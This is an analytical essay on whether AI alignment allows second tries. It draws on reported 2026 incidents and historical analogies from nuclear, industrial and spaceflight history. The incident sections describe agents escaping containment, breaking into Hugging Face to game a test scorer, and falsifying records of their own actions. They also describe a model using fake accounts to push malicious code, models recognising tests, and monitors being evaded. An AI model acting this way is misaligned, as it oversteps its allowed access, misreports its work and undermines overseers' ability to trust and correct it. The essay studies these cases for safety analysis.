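| France's defence in 1940 | An opponent can look for the weak point, and the defender may learn of it too late | France knew it had an enemy, and that enemy was human |
| Germany's attack in 1940 | A side with one try can still succeed | Germany had to defeat an opponent, whereas developers want to avoid creating one |
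| Galileo and Voyager 1 | People can sometimes correct a system they cannot reach | Both spacecraft could wait safely for months while engineers worked |
| The moon landing | People can succeed at something new and dangerous on the first try | Engineers could rehearse in similar conditions, with machines that had no aims of their own |
| A bomb that might ignite the atmosphere | Safe small tests may say little about a larger one that could kill everyone | Physicists could estimate the danger from known laws, and a weaker AI may give warnings that a smaller bomb would not |

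## What AI systems have shown on the disputed points

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These break-ins were visible warnings, which a series of ever larger bombs would not provide. Evidence from that year also bears on how closely tests resemble real use, and on how much of what developers learn from one generation of AI still applies to the next.

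### Tests that an AI may recognise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the most capable models from the developer Anthropic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

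A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used to try to count the cases in which the suspicion mattered. An investigator reviews each transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did, with tools that read patterns inside the model's network. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that those patterns connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. In four recent Anthropic models, the share of transcripts that scored at least 6 was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

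cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that suggest the opposite danger. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a mistake in the set-up, the models were on the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A model that believes it is in an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

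The 96% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model suspects a test during real work. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in ten of the situations where it does not suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.4% of them. If it suspects one in only 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 8% of those, which is twenty times as often. But if it is just as suspicious during real work, the two rates will be the same, and the tests will have given the right answer. (Apart from the 96%, these numbers are invented.)

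Comparing tests of AI to ground tests of spacecraft therefore understates the difficulty of testing AI. AI developers have to reproduce the conditions of real use, and they also need the model either not to notice that it is being tested or to behave the same way when it does. The evidence on this point favours Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo fairly strongly, since models are often aware of being tested, and this awareness was highest in the newest of the four Anthropic models. The evidence does not show that any of these models was hiding dangerous aims.

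### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking a very hard cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they improvised a message board, got online and looked for ways to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

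Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded result of one of their own actions, though the investigators found only trial runs that were easy to notice. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

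Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they thought the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

The incident supports Marks's prediction that AI systems would misbehave visibly before they were good at hiding it. It also makes more concrete one of Carlsmith's scenarios, where a group of AIs cooperates to do what none could do alone. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of cooperating came from training on team tasks. But the agents were pursuing a test score, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they planned to take power. The investigation was also narrow, because OpenAI's agreement with the researchers excluded the company's safeguards and almost all of the data came from a single week.

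The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning from the days when things went wrong. This gave them a great advantage over the board that studied Mars Observer, whose transmitter was off when the spacecraft failed. Future investigators may have less of this evidence. AISI finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

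### What happened after each repair

OpenAI had several chances to correct the problem in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's account and Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

| Sign of trouble | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was | On 4 July, agents' activity put an internal server out of action |
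| The outage of 4 July | Staff closed one route, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the server | By 8 July, agents were back online with a new message board |
| A security alert on 19 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, paused training for two weeks and tightened its controls | On 20 September, another agent reached the internet through a gap in the controls |
| The escape of 20 September | OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until 1 October | In November, OpenAI described new containment measures and a system for halting its models |

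The September escape was much smaller than the July attack. A single agent working on an information-search task sent questions to a public chatbot. The August controls may therefore have helped, although Kahn warns that OpenAI's report may not cover everything that happened that weekend. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI's kill switch failed, so one of the things that went wrong was a means of correction, as with Viking 1.

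According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The main problem in July was that nobody gave the order to stop the agents, so a faster halt would not have solved it. The agents had their new message board on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came eleven days later. Even then, OpenAI did not immediately know what its agents had done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Anthropic took even longer to find one of its own four incidents, which took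 place in January 2026. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. Anthropic discovered it in August, then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

A halt order also has to reach the agents by a route they cannot block. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If the halting system depended on a cluster like that, agents with the same access might be able to disable it.

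These events give some support to both sides. People noticed the failures early enough to stop the systems and try again, which is what Yudkowsky's critics hope for. But fixing them took more than one attempt, and the first repair lasted only a few days. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that safeguards can fail when people need them, and a project with no second chance could not tolerate such failures.

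Surviving a failure also doesn't mean it can be undone. Kahn reports that in some of the incidents, OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images onto the internet. OpenAI could fix its servers, but it can't make the images private again once strangers have seen them.

### Learning from one generation to the next

AISI had its own incident while testing an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, in a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*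 (2026).

AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and made changes before resuming most of its work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes, which included tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. If better training explains it, developers learned something from one model that helped them with the next, as Christiano and Marks expect. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised the tests, the improvement may disappear in real use. Evaluation awareness therefore makes it hard to tell whether a particular model is safe and whether developers are learning.

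The Hugging Face break-in is a clearer case of a lesson that people had learned, but not well enough. AI researchers have known for at least a decade that systems trained to earn a score may find ways to earn it without doing the task. In a well-known example that OpenAI gives, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it.

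Before OpenAI searched the old records, it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting such behaviour. As with Mars Observer's valves, people knew where to look in hindsight. Developers had seen the general problem in weaker AIs, but not the form it would take when hundreds of agents could share what they found.

Anthropic's risk assessments also show how well a judgement about one generation of models holds for the next. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models from the summer of 2025 and put the risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic also argued that the assessment would apply to future models within certain limits, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*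 (2025).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the following August, makes a similar argument, citing the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The report adds that this experience could be misleading if abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, or if evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

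By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Less than a year of further experience had made the company less confident, though this does not prove the 2025 judgement wrong, because that judgement applied to different models and no catastrophe followed.

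Based on experience with earlier models, AISI warned in May 2026 that people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode unless someone intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) compared this prediction with AISI's later tests of new models. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, as AISI had predicted, and some were weakening faster than it had expected.

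An error about speed matters if developers are relying on having enough time to respond. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges a related difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company wants to write them, but says each new level of AI capability brings new complexity that makes it hard to be as rigorous as those industries.

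In these examples people learned from earlier systems, as Christiano expected, though not always enough, as Yudkowsky warned. The examples are weak evidence about how much carries over, because the generations are only months apart and the developers changed many things at once. Developers could produce better evidence by publishing detailed predictions about each new model before testing it, then reporting which ones came true. A series of these results would show whether predictions get worse when the jump in capability is larger, which is what the two sides disagree about.

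### Low risk because of limited capability

A model may be safe because it would not cause a catastrophe or because it could not. Only the first kind of safety will last as models become more capable. METR tried to judge how much each kind supported Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk as of July 2026.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

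The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The result supports the pessimists' important point that the good record so far owes little to proven success at alignment. It does not support their further claim that alignment will fail, because a shortage of evidence that models are aligned is not evidence that they are misaligned.

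The limits on what AI systems can do are also changing. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks whose results people can check.

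In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A safety argument based on what models cannot do needs rechecking each time they improve.

Anthropic's Risk Report considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. For misaligned models used inside the company, it concludes that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm of either kind. The incidents of 2026 tested safeguards only against harm from which society could recover, because none of the systems involved could have caused an irreversible loss for humanity, however badly its developers responded. Yudkowsky and his critics would both have expected people to survive failures by systems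 that weak, so the fact that people survived is little evidence for one view over the other.

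## Precedents from nuclear, industrial and political history

One lost spacecraft or one fallen country is a very small sample, and today's AI systems are too weak to stand in for a superintelligence. Some writers have therefore collected many precedents, including cases from the history of nuclear weapons, the conquest of Mexico and the electrification of factories. A large collection can support stronger conclusions than a single case, provided its compiler looked equally hard for cases that ended well and cases that ended badly.

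### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed the research that draws lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. The search covered two databases of academic journals, a server for unpublished papers and the open web, and was limited to English-language works that mentioned artificial intelligence together with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" or "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency). Hatz then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works that qualified.

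To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear case. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without studying any nuclear history or theory in enough depth, works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that only wanted existing treaties to cover AI weapons. The 43 that remained fall into four areas:

- how people first tried to control a transformative technology, mostly from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war
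- strategy and security among rival states
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a single country, where the model is often nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons

The rule about recommendations probably excludes work by people who studied nuclear history and decided that it held no lessons for AI, because they would have little reason to recommend anything. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful, but the sample consists largely of people who had found a use for it. The review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison, which is what Hatz set out to map.

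Even these researchers list many differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. AI also changes faster, and people agree much less about its dangers than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* cautions, however, that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

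Hatz's main finding is that several uses of the comparison don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. Critics often reject the comparison because of such differences.

One use of a historical precedent is to supply a concept. In the Cold War, "mutual assured destruction" meant that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Comparing the two helps explain the newer idea, in which rivals would act before the danger arrived instead of retaliating afterwards.

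Precedents can also serve as warnings. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals will see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead the same way.

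History can also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control of atomic energy, and an official American report later set out how this might work. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite that report in arguing that AI may need measures of similar scope. RAND (2025) describes a workshop in which participants imagined a future with AI that they would like to live in and worked backwards to ways of reaching it, using historical examples to broaden their thinking.

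### Why predictions need a closer match

Hatz's finding doesn't extend to predictions. Anyone can define mutual assured AI malfunction without knowing whether it would work, but predicting that it would keep the peace requires showing that rivals could detect an attempt to build superintelligence and sabotage it in time. The success of nuclear deterrence is not proof of this, because deterrence depended on each side's ability to strike back after an attack.

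The warning from the Baruch Plan is partly a prediction about how governments will respond to an unequal offer. It also depends on why the plan failed, just as the lesson from the fall of France depends on why France fell. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study is among the 43, blame Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If the Soviet Union mainly objected to giving up sovereignty, it might have rejected a fair plan too.

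Toby Ord makes a more specific forecast in another work that Hatz reviewed. Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord argues that even with equally tight security, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak at a similar rate. Rival teams would then be close behind, so a developer who left safety work until the last moment would have hardly any time for it. He may well be right, but the forecast assumes that AI secrets leak much as nuclear ones did. A study of security at AI companies would test that assumption better than more research on the 1940s.

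Hatz accepts that copying a nuclear policy directly would require close similarity. Hatz also reports that several of the researchers are cautious because there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed.

Predictions about nuclear weapons could also go badly wrong. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls President Kennedy's warning that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever acquired them, and South Africa later gave them up. Kennedy's warning may still have been reasonable, because such fears led governments to negotiate the non-proliferation treaty of 1968.

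Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* why they chose the nuclear comparison. They say that it involves comparable risks, has the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust, and is one about which AI researchers already share intuitions. They add that using several comparisons would fragment the argument of a short paper. That is a good reason to choose an example to explain an idea, but it has no bearing on whether AI arms control would succeed.

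Fujimoto and Benz's own account of inspections shows where the comparison fails. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up one type of missile but could keep another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will prove harmful. In Bartha's terms this is a critical disanalogy, at least for a treaty limiting what AI systems may do. A treaty limiting computer chips might avoid the problem, because inspectors can count chips.

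### A catalogue of a hundred precedents

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) describes thirteen ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and gives precedents for each, roughly a hundred in all. Cortés and Pizarro illustrate how a small force can take over an empire. The Praetorian Guard, which once auctioned off the Roman throne, illustrates the danger of hiring protectors more powerful than oneself. Miller wrote the essay with extensive help from ChatGPT and Gemini.

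Miller's stated aim is to show that worries about superintelligence extend patterns people have already seen, and a list of real examples can do that. But Miller also opens each of the thirteen sections by asserting "a significant risk of catastrophe". That is a claim about likelihood, which a list made up almost entirely of disasters cannot support.

One of Miller's better analogies is Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The company's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and made the engine run cleanly until the test was over. In normal driving, the car polluted far more. Miller concludes that an AI could similarly learn to behave well during safety tests while pursuing a different aim whenever it infers that it isn't being tested.

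Volkswagen's deception worked because its software could recognise the test and the company gained by passing it. Both conditions can hold for AI, since models often recognise tests and developers train them partly on their scores. But Volkswagen's engineers had a reason to cheat and deliberately wrote the software to do it. In an AI system, training would have to produce both an aim and the habit of concealing it, and the Volkswagen case doesn't show how often that happens. It does show that a strict test can fail in this way, which is a good reason for developers to compare behaviour inside and outside tests.

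Miller calls it "entirely predictable" that someone at Volkswagen would find a way to cheat. A researcher could check this by counting how many of the carmakers that faced the same test cheated. If most did, the pressure to pass the test would explain a lot, but a low count would raise the question of what was different about Volkswagen. The count would still miss any company that cheated without getting caught, so when companies deceive, the historical record may leave out failures as well as successes.

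The entry on Soviet nail factories is much weaker. Miller writes that planners set targets by weight, so factories made a few huge, useless nails. Miller concludes that an AI may likewise pursue the measure its developers chose at the expense of what they wanted. A commenter found that the giant nails apparently come from a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Another commenter, who has a PhD in economics, replied that they had heard the example "many, many times".

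The cartoon still illustrates the idea, and Miller's general point holds because the catalogue also includes real cases. Chinese milk suppliers, for example, added the industrial chemical melamine to watered-down milk so it would pass a protein test, and babies died. A reader suggested a real Soviet replacement, the "Ryazan miracle", in which a regional party leader had almost all the local cattle slaughtered to meet a meat target and then promised even more meat the following year.

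Miller says that ChatGPT and Gemini make surprisingly different errors, so it helps to consult both. This may not help with a popular legend, since both models could have learned it from the same sources. People who know the subject can make the same mistake, as the economist's reply shows. Checking each story against an original record takes longer, but it would have caught the error about the nails and Miller's statement that the French thought the Ardennes impassable, when they expected an army to get through slowly.

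Another reader asked for examples of societies and living things that fought back successfully, and pointed out that cancer and parasites haven't wiped out life and that most governments aren't controlled by their own guards. Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

Some of Miller's own entries contain such successes. The Janissaries, an elite corps that the Ottoman sultans raised from boys taken from Christian families, were loyal for generations before they began to mutiny and kill sultans. A search for counterexamples would count those generations as evidence too. They might not reassure Yudkowsky, because a guard that seizes power after a century of loyalty has still failed, and with superintelligence one such failure could be final. But studying the loyal period would help to show what kept the corps loyal for so long, and whether anything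 similar could restrain an AI.

### The steam engine as a measure of difficulty

The same piece of history can support opposite conclusions. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of people's views on how hard it will be to align a superintelligence, with the steam engine towards the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the graph to argue that the problem is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. In that case, he does not expect them to fail.

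Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that people would probably still die in that case. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 but could not make it work well and gave up. Later inventors improved on it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle after four years of work. It had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine having to build such a vehicle in 1765, with only the steam pumps to learn from, knowing that any mistake would kill them.

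For AI, this means methods that worked on one model might fail on the next because of problems that developers could easily fix, but a superintelligence might escape before they did. Dickens adds that a company could know how to align its system but skip the work to beat a competitor. Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate is about a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over.

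Several commenters thought that Dickens had misread the graph. One took it to measure roughly how many hours of work, of any kind, alignment will need. Another thought that "steam engine" described a world in which developers do not have to succeed on the first try. If the second reading is right, Dickens and Hubinger may agree about steam engines and disagree about whether AI belongs at the "steam engine" point on the graph.

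Dickens's history exposes a problem with using past inventions to measure difficulty. The effort that went into the steam engine included decades of failed attempts that inventors learned from. Nobody knows how much effort it would have taken without those failures, so the total is a poor guide to a project that must succeed without any.

The missing brakes are a less convincing example of a danger that nobody could foresee. Steam pumps didn't need brakes, but cart drivers already knew that a heavy vehicle needs a way to stop, so Cugnot may have overlooked a lesson from a different kind of machine. One crash also doesn't show that failure is likely whenever engineers try something new, as another commenter pointed out in objecting to Dickens's "likely".

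### Electricity, the bomb and the speed of change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call even electricity and the internet "normal", so they don't use the word to mean unimportant. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

The history of factories explains why they expect this. Early factories ran on steam from one large central power plant. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recounts that the first attempts to electrify them brought little advantage. Factories gained much more once they supplied power separately to many small machines. On this view, AI will also spread slowly, because people first have to find good uses for it, and then industries and sometimes laws have to adapt.

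*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, objects that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike anything before it. It also disputes a comparison with the personal computer and prefers social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. The two sides disagree about the reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one, and each can find a group that gives the answer it expects. Figures on how quickly people adopt AI would help, but they have to measure the relevant kind of adoption, because a worker can start using a chatbot long before an employer reorganises the business around it.

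Nuclear history suggests a much shorter timescale. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. No industry had to reorganise first, because a single government could build and use the bomb.

The two comparisons fit different dangers. Slow adoption may limit harms that depend on widespread use, such as sudden job losses. It offers much less protection against an AI that does damage from inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the harm did not depend on customers adopting them. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, their comparison with electricity is of little use in judging the kind of disaster that Yudkowsky fears.

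People can also agree on policy while preferring different comparisons. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) describes what Narayanan and Kapoor's camp shares with the camp behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Both camps think alignment is unsolved and that safety cannot depend on training alone. They want independent audits, limits on AI control of critical systems, and measures to prevent AI from improving itself without anyone monitoring it.

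In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear weapons when discussing its worst risks, to the Industrial Revolution when discussing its effects on work, and to earlier computers when discussing how it spreads, so no single comparison has to fit every question. Makrehchi also lists past upheavals, including the invention of writing, the Black Death and the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed all of them.

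That list has the opposite problem to Miller's. No historian could list an event that ended humanity, because no one would be left to write about it. Past survival is therefore weak evidence that people would survive a danger on that scale. It is better evidence about smaller shocks, because many societies collapsed while others survived to record it.

Makrehchi's proposed tests are more useful than the list because their results would give a reason to prefer one comparison over another, which history alone does not. He suggests checking, for example, whether AI systems can substantially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harms grow faster than people's ability to control them.

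### Four technologies compared on the same criteria

The choice of analogy matters because governments may write rules to fit it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure and end up with rules that contradict one another.

Vermeer tries to make the choice more systematic by asking the same questions about four technologies. He picked them mainly because influential people had already proposed using them as models for AI, and also because they differ from one another. He did not pick them for having failed. The table gives his answers, with his verdict on each attempt at governance in the last row:

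| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Mostly successful | Mostly successful | Failed after early success | Successful in the 1970s, failed in 2018 |

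The encryption case is the clearest failure. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export to protect national security, but the policy partly harmed that security. Determined users abroad obtained strong encryption anyway, and American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Developers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, which left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

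Vermeer concludes from these cases that governments may be able to adapt nuclear agreements if AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment they can monitor. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he suggests following the example of genetic engineering, where scientists worked out rules together, and avoiding the approach that failed with encryption.

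This is a better method than collecting disasters, but four cases are too few to show which characteristics matter. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and Vermeer has at most one example of any combination. Encryption is the only technology in the table without controllable physical assets, and its governance failed most clearly. But government and business also came into direct conflict over encryption, and either fact could explain the failure. Vermeer says he chose the criteria because one or more of the four cases shared them, so the same cases cannot test whether he chose well.

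AI may resemble uranium in some ways and encryption software in others. Training the most powerful models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can try to track as they track uranium. But once a developer releases a trained model, other people can copy it as easily as encryption software. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, point out that this copying problem has no direct equivalent for uranium.

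Genetic engineering allows a closer comparison, because the same field produced both a success and a failure. In the early 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited despite regulations against it and public warnings from other researchers. Vermeer attributes the earlier success to a small community with shared values and a narrow set of safety questions. By 2018, there were many more researchers, more money was at stake, and people disagreed about ethics as well as safety.

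Vermeer concluded that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail unless people first agreed about the risks. A 2023 open letter called for a pause, but even many of its signatories ignored it. He thought a serious incident might change this. OpenAI did pause some of its work twice in 2026 after its agents escaped their controls, but a two-week pause in one company's training doesn't show that its competitors would agree to stop too.

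## How often new spacecraft and rockets fail

Miller's catalogue lists many failures but few successes, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Researchers can estimate one for rockets and satellites, because launches are hard to hide and there are lists of them going back to 1957.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a reference class, calculated here by dividing the number of failures by the number of attempts. To estimate the chance that a new rocket will fail, an engineer can start from the base rate for earlier new rockets and adjust it for anything unusual about this one. But the engineer first has to decide which rockets count as new and what counts as a failure, and either decision can change the estimate a lot.

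### Small satellites

Many small satellites are their builders' first spacecraft. The most common kind is the CubeSat, whose basic unit is a 10-centimetre cube. Michael Swartwout (2016) of Saint Louis University graded 288 CubeSats launched from 2000 to 2015 by outcome: lost at launch, dead on arrival in orbit, failed early, partly successful or fully successful. Of these, 245 reached orbit.

About 25% of recent CubeSats were dead on arrival, another 12% failed early, and 50% succeeded at least partly, according to a talk by Swartwout reported in *Only Half of the CubeSats Deployed into Space Work* (Schultz, 2016). Swartwout mainly blamed organisations building their first satellite with little or no testing in space-like conditions. Experience makes a large difference even among universities. According to The Space Review, about a quarter of satellites from the best-equipped universities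 were dead on arrival or failed early, compared with more than three fifths of those from universities that had launched three or fewer satellites.

*Small-Satellite Mission Failure Rates* (Jacklin, 2019), a NASA study, covers satellites of up to about 500 kg launched from 2000 to 2016. Jacklin counted a mission as a failure if it achieved very little of what its builders had planned, and as a partial failure if it met a significant objective but missed others. A satellite that never sent a signal was a failure, even if its builders called it a success because it had taught their students something.

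The yearly figures add up to 522 satellites, with 322 successes (62%), 49 partial failures (9%) and 151 failures (29%). Jacklin's figure for total failures is lower, at 24%, because it averages the yearly percentages, which gives the six satellites from 2004 as much weight as the 88 from 2013. Jacklin adds about 6% for satellites lost when their rockets failed.

Some of the 151 may have worked, because Jacklin assumed that a satellite had failed if he could find no report on it after launch. He reasoned that researchers like to publish their successes. Swartwout (2021) counted unknown outcomes separately, and found 173 unknown and 447 known for missions from 1999 to 2019. The outcome was unknown for about 40% of the missions by established builders of large spacecraft, but for only about a sixth of those by hobbyists. *Failure rate of cubesats depends on who's building them* (de Selding)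 describes CubeSat operators as no more open about outcomes than large aerospace companies. Comparisons between types of builder are therefore less reliable than the sample sizes suggest.

In Jacklin's data, the share of small-satellite missions that failed completely rose from 19% in 2000–2008 to 33% in 2009–2016, despite growing experience with such satellites. Jacklin suggests that missions had become more ambitious and that software testing had not kept up with the software. Jackson Wagner, the former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes the opposite trend. Wagner says that about half of the CubeSats launched up to 2009 were dead on arrival or lost within days, but that the figure later fell to around 20%.

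Repeated designs probably explain much of this difference. Jacklin left out 270 satellites, mostly copies of earlier ones, because their operators rarely say which have failed. Wagner attributes most of the improvement to such copies and to small teams buying parts that had already flown, so the makers of those parts got several tries. Whether small satellites became more or less reliable over those years therefore depends on whether the reference class includes the copies.

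### Larger satellites and missions beyond Earth

For larger satellites, researchers usually measure how long they last. In *Satellite and satellite subsystems reliability*, Castet and Saleh (2009) used data on 1,584 satellites launched into Earth orbit between January 1990 and October 2008. They could not just divide failures by launches, because satellites still working at the end of the study could fail later.

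Statisticians deal with this problem using the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates survival one period at a time. Suppose that 100 satellites reach orbit and five fail in their first year. Another 20 then leave the sample, because they have been in orbit for only a year. If three of the remaining 75 fail in their second year, the chance of surviving both years is 95/100 × 72/75, or 91.2%.

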